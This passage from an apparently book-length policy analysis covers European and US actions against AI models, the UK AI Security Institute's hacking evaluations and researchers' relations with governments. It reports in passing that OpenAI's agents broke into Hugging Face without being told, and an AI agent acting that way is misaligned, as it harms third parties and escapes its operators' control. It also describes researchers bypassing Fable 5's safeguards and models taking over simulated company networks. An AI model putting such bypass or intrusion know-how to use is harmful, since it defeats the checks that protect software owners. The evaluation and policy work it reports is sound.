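The full text of the ruling shows that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out in an analysis that PPC Land summarises. The ruling was easy to misread at first, because the court announced the result in March and its reasons became public in May. The day after the ruling, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described it as overturning the substance of Europe's only final GDPR decision of this kind.

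The 2023 order is on firmer legal ground than the fine. Ireland was not yet responsible for OpenAI when the Garante issued the order, and the judge noted that the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures in an emergency. The law limits such measures to three months. In January 2025 the Garante also restricted the use of Italians' data by the two companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had gained millions of downloads in a few days (Garante Privacy, 2026).

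### An export licence for a chatbot

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models to protect software. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. A week earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing and explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

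At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The company would now need a licence to export or transfer either model to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to the text printed in News Times (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

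This type of letter lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that its product needs a licence, without writing a rule for the whole industry. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited rules on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

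American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The licence requirement therefore covered a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

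A rule about nationality was a poor way to address a weakness in a safeguard, because an American criminal could exploit the weakness as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, Americans would have kept access to a model with the same flaw. The rule makes more sense if officials were worried mainly about foreign intelligence services, but those services can presumably use American identities.

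The legal basis is also uncertain. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company exports anything when a person abroad types a question and receives a reply. The model stays on the company's computers, and only text crosses the border. Lutnick withdrew the order before a court had to decide.

### Was the weakness serious?

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and large investor in Anthropic. The researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

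Anthropic complained that evening that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had reviewed a demonstration and describes the flaws in it as few, minor and already known. The company said it had spent weeks before the release testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests.

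Two weeks later, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reported that all eight models it tested could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. If that is right, the weakness gave attackers almost nothing new, and denying Fable 5 to foreigners did not protect anyone from a Chinese model with the same ability.

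Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Anyone with the Amazon report could check the company's claim by giving the other models the same task, but no independent laboratory appears to have published such a test. The software developer Simon Willison called the directive "nuts" (Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*), but he was reacting to Anthropic's statement and had not tested the weakness.

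*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards made it refuse some of their questions or pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator who receives an answer from Opus learns little about Fable.

Officials still had a reasonable worry on 12 June. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 uses the same underlying model. Within three days of its release, someone had got past a safeguard, and officials couldn't be sure the next person wouldn't get further.

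Suppose keeping Fable 5 offline costs users and Anthropic $20 million a day, and a serious bypass would let attackers do $1 billion of damage a day. Switching the model off is worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is serious exceeds 2%. An official who puts the chance at 5% on Friday evening is right to act. If tests over the weekend lower that estimate to 0.5%, each further day offline costs $20 million and prevents only $5 million of expected harm. Keeping the order in place could therefore have been a mistake by the middle of the following week, even if it was sensible when Lutnick signed it.

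This reasoning gives less support to the restriction on Mythos 5. Its users were selected partners who already had access to the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, so a hole in those safeguards gave them nothing new. The order also stopped them from using the model to find flaws before attackers did.

### Eighteen days in June

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it without a licence to a list of approved organisations. The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he wrote of "significant progress" and said the department had evaluated the risk of diversion, meaning the models reaching people who should not have them.

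Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He again referred to diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fortune (2026) reports that he also spoke of ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. An outsider can't tell from either reason what evidence changed his mind.

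Anthropic says it worked with the government to train a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but doesn't attribute that figure to an outside tester. If attempts were independent and 1% succeeded, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and it also monitors users for repeated attempts.

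The new classifier blocks more harmless requests from programmers. That may be justified if it closes a dangerous hole, but it doesn't seem justified if eight other models offer the same help.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they did think this of the old safeguards, their opinion undermines the department's case for the order. But the public has only Anthropic's summary of that opinion, because officials had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments.

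Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, assign staff to joint research, and provide computing for government tests. These commitments are voluntary, but the company made them while the government was blocking its newest products. Some may well improve safety. Lutnick got them from one company through private talks, whereas a legislature could have required them of every developer after a public debate.

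### What independence, reasons and appeals changed

Commerce timed its order better than the Garante did. It acted three days after the release, when a real weakness would have had little time to cause harm, and Anthropic could restore the model as easily as it had withdrawn it. Italy's urgency is harder to understand, because the leak was ten days old and the dispute about training data could have waited a few more weeks. Both orders were disproportionate, because each took away a whole product when officials objected to part of it, although many Italians could use a VPN to get around OpenAI's block, while nobody could get around Anthropic's.

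The two orders differed most in how much outsiders could learn about them. The Garante published its grounds at once and its conditions eleven days later, so lawyers could say which were weak and other European regulators could decide whether to follow. The Commerce Department hadn't published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. The public first read the letter when Bloomberg obtained it on 16 June. Two days later, members of both parties in Congress asked Lutnick for the order's legal and technical basis, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

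The department had good reason to keep the details of the bypass secret, but it could have published the legal basis, the kind of harm it feared and the conditions for lifting the order. It could also have given Anthropic the technical evidence privately on the first day.

Openness did not make Italy faster. ChatGPT was gone for about four weeks, and Fable 5 for less than three.

Independence mattered more for trust than for accuracy. The Garante had nothing obvious to gain from hurting OpenAI, and it later treated a Chinese chatbot similarly. Lutnick served a president whose administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the June order, and the quick withdrawal is some evidence against it. But the department did little to remove the suspicion. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee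 in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). An independent regulator can still make mistakes, as the Garante did when it kept a case that belonged to Ireland.

A right of appeal would probably not have put either model back online sooner. When OpenAI challenged its €15 million fine, 37 days passed between the judge scheduling a first hearing and suspending the payment, longer than ChatGPT was offline. Both companies negotiated instead. Appeals matter more for what a regulator does afterwards, and for how carefully it explains its decisions when it knows a judge may read them. OpenAI got the fine annulled because a court could review the Garante's powers. Anthropic's position was much weaker because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal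 agencies in court. It could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond the statute.

An emergency measure under the GDPR's one-stop shop expires after three months at most, but Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", so Anthropic needed him to lift it. A short automatic expiry would have had little downside, because Lutnick could have renewed the order if he still had evidence for it.

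In its first statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process, but people who think it releases models too readily should want one too, because officials can also use the same informal power to let a dangerous model through. DW reports that the administration has since asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, which is even less formal than an order. A company can't appeal a request, and officials don't have to publish their reasons for making one.

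## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

When the US Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, outsiders had little besides Anthropic's word to judge how serious the weakness was. The United Kingdom has spent three years building the AI Security Institute, a public laboratory that can check such claims itself. It is probably the best answer any government has given to the complaint that officials don't understand AI. But the institute can't order developers to do anything, so its record is also evidence of how much expertise can achieve without that power.

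### How Britain built a laboratory

The institute began in early 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. ChatGPT had been out for a few months, and a prominent open letter had called for a pause in training more powerful models. The government gave the taskforce £100 million, according to Kraus. In November 2023, the month of the summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls it the first publicly backed institute of its kind in the world.

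The institute's funding continued after a change of government. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 spending plans set aside £240 million for it, or £60 million a year if spread evenly over four years. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg article in NDTV Profit, describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. At the chip prices assumed earlier for SB 1047, £60 million wouldn't pay for the computing to train one very large model, but testing a model takes far less computing than training it.

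The institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. It pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count its recruitment as a success. Some researchers may accept lower pay because they get to examine models that few other outsiders see. If so, an institute without access to those models would eventually lose staff as well as data.

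Developers give the institute their unreleased models under voluntary agreements. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told Parliament that the institute was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models. Agreeing gives companies expert testing that they can mention to customers, and it weakens the case for making tests compulsory.

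In a July 2026 reorganisation, ministers announced that the institute would move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reports. The move may help an urgent warning reach the prime minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet too, although, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*, more senior ministers still control the spending.

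The institute lacks the independence of a regulator like Italy's Garante because ministers set its budget and remit. Parliament's oversight has also been patchy. The chairman of the Business and Trade Committee complained that MPs had asked to meet the institute in July and received no confirmation until September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute then proposed a date when Parliament wasn't sitting.

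### How it tested Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at hacking. Testers connect a model to software that lets it run commands and read the results, and they cap the number of tokens it may use, since a model that can work for longer usually gets further. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of task they then give it.

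The simpler kind is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve something hidden in it. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

Each challenge tests only a few skills, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt.

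It took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes equipment that controls physical machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems there, so the test is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

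The institute later received a newer version of the model. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. After three successes in ten, a model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved, because no model had completed it before.

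The simulations are also easier than many real targets. They have no staff watching for intruders, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. This may be because real networks are harder to break into than the test ones.

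These tests also measured what a model can do when told to attack, not how often it would attack without being told. The latter is what mattered when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

The institute tracks progress by estimating the longest hacking task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would almost triple at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

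The institute acknowledges that these figures are rough. It timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. The test had no tasks hard enough to measure the model's limits, so the institute is building new simulations with active defences.

On the evidence test, this is among the best work any government has done on AI. A public body checked one of Anthropic's claims and published the doubts along with the scores. But a finding that agrees with a developer's announcement does not strain the institute's relationship with that developer. The institute would face a harder test if it found that a model was too dangerous to release after the developer had called it safe.

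### What its results changed

On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to British business leaders. They cited the institute's finding that the model was much better at hacking than any it had assessed before. They asked company boards to discuss cyber security, obtain a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. This is the clearest public case of the institute's results leading to government action, because the letter names the tests and came almost immediately after them.

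The action was mild. Kendall and Jarvis recommended the same precautions that companies should take against ordinary hackers, and no company had to take them. They also mentioned a bill to better protect essential services, but the government had introduced it the previous November, so Mythos Preview can't have prompted it.

The letter also simplified the science. The ministers wrote that the institute had assessed the capabilities of frontier models to be doubling every four months. The estimates the institute published in May covered the length of certain hacking tasks, and its February figure was 4.7 months. The institute may have given ministers a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview, but in May it said it was unclear whether a faster trend had begun. Four months may prove right for hacking, but a business leader could easily think the figure applied to everything AI does.

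There is more evidence about developers' safeguards, but it is harder to check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan describes working with developers to find and fix flaws before many people use the models. He is praising his own government's institute, and he names no flaws or companies.

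OpenAI and Anthropic supplied better evidence in September 2025, when both wrote that they had strengthened their safeguards after the institute's testers got past them. A company that publishes such a statement admits that its safeguards failed, though it may also look responsible for doing so. Outsiders cannot judge how much harm the repairs prevented, or whether the companies would have found the same weaknesses themselves.

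Amazon's researchers got around some of the Fable 5 safeguards that the institute had examined, so the institute's testers don't find everything. This was at most a partial failure by the institute, because it had been looking for a universal jailbreak and Amazon's method apparently wasn't one.

No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or postponed a release because of the institute's results. Anthropic announced its own restrictions on Mythos Preview before the institute published anything about the model. The institute had seen the model by then and may have influenced the company privately, but that is a guess.

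Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up bodies similar to the AI Security Institute, often with British help, and that several of them use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. Evaluators in the United States use it too. Other governments can therefore copy some of the institute's expertise, although they still need access to the models.

### From safety to security

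On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse. The government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which Kraus contrasts with its 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

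Kyle's explanation was about focus, and he didn't argue that biased AI systems had become less harmful. The announcement came just after a summit in Paris where the United States and Britain both refused to sign a statement on AI ethics and the American vice president complained of "hand-wringing about safety". British ministers had good reasons to want friendly relations with the new administration in Washington, so politics was probably at least part of the reason.

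The institute's focus on security can be defended on its merits. Its technical staff of about a hundred can't study every harm from AI, and other British regulators already handle discrimination and personal data. Few of those regulators could test whether a model helps someone make a weapon.

The institute also changed less than its new name suggests. In a written statement on 24 February, the government warned Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and it called the institute critical to dealing with those risks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Research on loss of control therefore survived the renaming, and researchers who worry about bias lost a potential ally. Still, the episode shows how easily a minister can change what the institute studies.

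### The bill that never came

Before winning the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, ministers still haven't introduced a bill to impose them. Kraus noted in August 2025 that the government had kept delaying its AI legislation but had published a plan for AI's economic opportunities.

The government instead wants existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, using the institute's findings, as a minister explained in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. That can work when a regulator already covers the harm. Kyle's letter named child sexual abuse as part of the institute's work, and ten months later Grok was producing illegal images of children. Ofcom could open an investigation because it had legal powers over X. But no British regulator decides whether a frontier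 model is safe enough to release, so if the institute found that one wasn't, it would be unclear who should act.

Ministers can reasonably fear that a bad law would be worse than none. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April and a newer version passed in May, so a statute that named particular tests would soon have been out of date. Companies that are forced to hand over a model may provide only the minimum, while a company that cooperates willingly might lend its engineers and explain its safeguards. These arguments are stronger against a detailed statute than against a short one that requires developers to give the institute access and lets its staff choose the tests.

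### Washington asks to test first

The weakness of voluntary access is that a developer can withhold a model from the institute. Anthropic did this on 1 September 2026, when it released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

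On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Reuters, in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, attributed this to Politico's two unnamed sources, one a senior official, and got no immediate reply from the White House or the companies. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had helped to silence CAISI in June. The official explains in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that these are American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

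That explanation is hard to reconcile with the access the institute had earlier in the year. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a British minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. The official's statement can be right only if US agencies had already finished with those models or nobody enforced the policy.

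The Americans had sensible reasons for wanting to go first. They could secure their own systems before others had the model, and each additional laboratory that holds it gives spies another place to steal it from. But if British testers have to wait, they may get the model too late for their findings to improve its safeguards before release. If a developer plans to release a model 30 days after finishing it, and US agencies use all 30 days that Trump's June order allows, the institute receives the model on the day of release.

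Britain regained its access by asking for it. On Monday 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The day before, The Telegraph had reported the American change of policy and said that Narayan had lobbied for it. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan credits talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland.

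Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since the start of September, and Narayan didn't list all the models it could now test, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever received that one. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

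A British law requiring access would not have overruled the White House, but it would have made Anthropic and OpenAI choose between an American request and their right to sell in Britain. They might have delayed their British releases, since Britain makes up only about 3% of the world economy. Even so, the law would have given ministers something to bargain with besides goodwill and a royal invitation.

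### What expertise is worth without power

In the earlier example, a £50 million test removed £100 million of expected harm, provided the developer repaired every flaw the testers found. If the developer repairs a flaw with probability q, the test removes q × £100 million of expected harm, so it is worth its cost only if q is at least one half.

Developers will usually fix a flaw when the fix is cheap, such as by training a new classifier to block one kind of request. They have much less reason to act if the only fix is to abandon a model that cost a billion pounds, especially when most of the harm would fall on other people. Voluntary testing is therefore likely to get many modest problems fixed but to have the least influence over the most dangerous models.

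The European Union's AI Office can fine a developer or recall a model, but it has only 36 evaluators. The British institute has about three times as many technical staff but can do neither. Officials with little knowledge may use their power to ban the wrong thing, and knowledgeable officials without power may be unable to stop a developer from releasing a model they believe is dangerous.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help set standards for private British testing companies and study how to verify what developers and AI agents have done. The verification research seems safer for the institute's independence. If the institute promoted a domestic testing industry, it would gain a stake in that industry's sales and might find it awkward to report that a British firm's tests were poor.

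The institute can also do useful work without anyone's permission by testing models whose weights are public. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. These estimates give ministers a rough idea of how long a restricted release protects anyone. If the more recent gap held for Mythos Preview, British hospitals and banks had until between August and November 2026 to repair their systems before criminals could download a similar model.

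Knowing about the deadline didn't oblige any hospital or bank to meet it. British ministers have paid for unusually good information about frontier models but have left most of the decisions that depend on it to American companies and the White House.

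## How researchers should relate to official agendas

The testers at Britain's AI Security Institute see many frontier models before the public does, but ministers decide which dangers they study. Other researchers who deal with governments also trade some choice over their work for access, though to a lesser degree. A government's official agenda is the risks and research questions that it names, funds and staffs at a given time. A researcher can join a body that carries out the agenda, take government grants, describe existing work in the agenda's terms, advise from outside, dissent in public, or refuse to take part. Some do several at once. For example, a professor might hold a government grant, sit on an advisory panel and sign an open letter against the minister responsible for both.

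### Pielke's four roles

*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., describes four roles scientists can play in policy. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in how officials use them. A science arbiter answers factual questions from officials, such as whether a model can take over a small company's network. An issue advocate uses evidence to argue for a particular policy, such as a compulsory month of testing. An honest broker sets out the available policies, including ones the broker dislikes, and leaves the choice to officials.

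Pielke thinks the right role for a scientist depends on the dispute. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so a forecast more or less settles what to do. But people who agreed on all the biology of abortion would still disagree about the law. Pure scientists and arbiters are useful in the first kind of dispute, and advocates and brokers in the second. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists argue for a policy while claiming only to report the facts.

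A serious criticism is that even the arbiter can't avoid value judgements. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists make one whenever they decide how much evidence is enough, because different mistakes harm different people. Suppose a minister asks whether a model is capable of serious attacks. A mistaken "yes" delays a harmless product at a cost of £50 million, and a mistaken "no" allows £950 million of damage. The tester should say yes if the chance that the model is capable of them is above 50/(50 + 950), or 5%. If the possible damage were £50 million, the threshold would be 50%. A tester whose data put the chance at 20% should therefore say yes in the first case and no in the second.

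The tester could report the 20% and let the minister choose the threshold. That is better, but the tester has still decided which tests to run and when to stop looking, and few ministers could review those decisions. An honest broker has a similar problem, since a list of policies that includes a moratorium reads differently from one that doesn't. Pielke suggests that a committee with varied members can do this job better than one person, but somebody has to appoint the committee. His roles are still useful for checking whether researchers are open about what they are doing, but adopting one doesn't make a researcher neutral.

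### Joining a public institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is legally an independent charity, but it depends heavily on public money. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told its chair that it should concentrate on defence and national security. He suggested that it might need new leaders and that the government could review its long-term funding.

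The institute agreed to do more defence work and planned to close projects on subjects such as online safety and health inequality. Some staff complained to the Charity Commission in August that the institute might collapse if the government withdrew its funding. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she was leaving.

Complying helped the institute keep its main funder, and its remaining researchers could expect officials to use their work. Kyle also had a reasonable case, since critics had accused the institute of lacking focus well before he wrote, and a government that provides most of the money may fairly ask what it is getting. But people who had joined to study health or online abuse lost their projects because a minister's priorities had changed, although no one had shown that those problems were less serious. Charitable status gave them little protection. A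 group can survive an argument with a minister if a fifth of its income comes from that government, but probably not if four-fifths does.

Researchers who work directly for a government have even less control. In June 2026, for example, officials stopped staff at CAISI, the US testing centre, from publishing.

### Taking a grant

A grant lets researchers keep their university jobs and, usually, the right to publish. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund offered up to £1 million per project. By February 2026 it had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries, and OpenAI had joined the funders.

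Private companies underinvest in this kind of research because a method that makes every developer's models easier to control benefits competitors and the public as well as the company that paid for it. The fund also gives mathematicians and economists who would never apply to an AI company a reason to work on the problem. The research is too recent to judge by its results.

AISI chooses the questions, though, and some of the money comes from companies whose models the researchers may criticise. Pooling that money in a public fund is better than having each company pay its own critics. A single grant is unlikely to corrupt anyone, but a field can come to depend on one funder without anyone behaving badly. If AISI paid for half of all academic work on the subject, a minister could shrink the field by cutting one budget line.

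### Changing the words

In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) had sent its outside partners a new research agreement. The institute had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected partners to contribute, and it asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". It had also removed work on tracing where digital content comes from and labelling AI-generated content.

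For some partners this was mostly a change of vocabulary. A test of a model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent is the same experiment whether its funder calls it safety or national security. A researcher who accepted the new wording kept a place in the consortium and gave up very little. But retitling a study of whether a hiring system rejects more women doesn't turn it into a study of a chatbot's political opinions. Researchers who studied hiring bias had to switch topics, leave, or pretend their work fit the new agenda.

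In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests looking for policies that reduce AI risk and also "genuinely" serve a government's other goals. Her examples include using AI to develop vaccines, which could also protect people from pathogens designed with AI, and preparing for cyberattacks on essential services. She warns against presenting safety policies under false pretences.

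As a practical check, researchers can ask whether they could show their grant application to both the minister and a sceptical colleague without embarrassment. Whittlestone also recommends trying to increase politicians' interest in safety, and preparing detailed policies for when that interest returns. Researchers who only describe their work in the terms of official agendas will do neither, and they may eventually stop asking questions that don't fit those agendas.

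### Advising from outside

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report, which California's expert group relied on. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated advisers for the first edition, published in January 2025. The writers kept control of the text and made no policy recommendations, so in Pielke's terms they were trying to be science arbiters.

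The United States took part in the first edition but declined to back the second, published in February 2026, according to *Time* magazine. Backers of the second edition included the United Kingdom, China and the European Union. The American decision did not stop publication or give Washington control of the findings. By contrast, member governments of the UN's climate panel approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later but also lets them bargain over the wording.

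Bengio's group kept its freedom but lost the support of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. That was probably a good trade, because officials in other countries, and in American states such as California, can still use the evidence. But the review isn't completely independent, since AISI provides its secretariat. It also makes no recommendations, so a minister can praise it without changing policy.

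### Dissenting from inside a company

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter about how fast their industry was developing its most capable models. The US government was treating a lead over China as a form of safety, so the signatories were at odds with the official agenda as well as with their employers' commercial interests.

The number of signatories made it hard to dismiss the worry as something only outsiders felt. It also protected the people who signed, because a company can dismiss one critic more easily than hundreds. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for a right to warn the public, and six of them withheld their names. California's SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is handling critical safety risks, so an engineer who signs a letter about the whole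 industry can't rely on its protection.

A letter is weak evidence of danger, though. The people who know most about unreleased models usually can't publish what they know, so readers see their concern without the reasons for it. Readers also can't tell from the number of signatures how many employees read the letter and disagreed. The letter's effect on policy is also hard to find. The White House accord that September, for example, did not commit companies to a slower pace.

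### Refusing: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most thoroughly documented refusal came from a company, Anthropic, whose Claude models American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. At first, officials didn't regard the limits as a security risk. They gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

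That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

A manufacturer can speak with authority about whether its product works. Whether surveillance law is out of date is mainly a political question, and Anthropic has no special right to answer it for the country, though like any company it has the right to decide what it sells.

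On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designations followed in early March.

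### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A 2010 defence procurement power | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| **Early ruling** | Suspended, 26 March 2026 | Left in force, 8 April 2026 |
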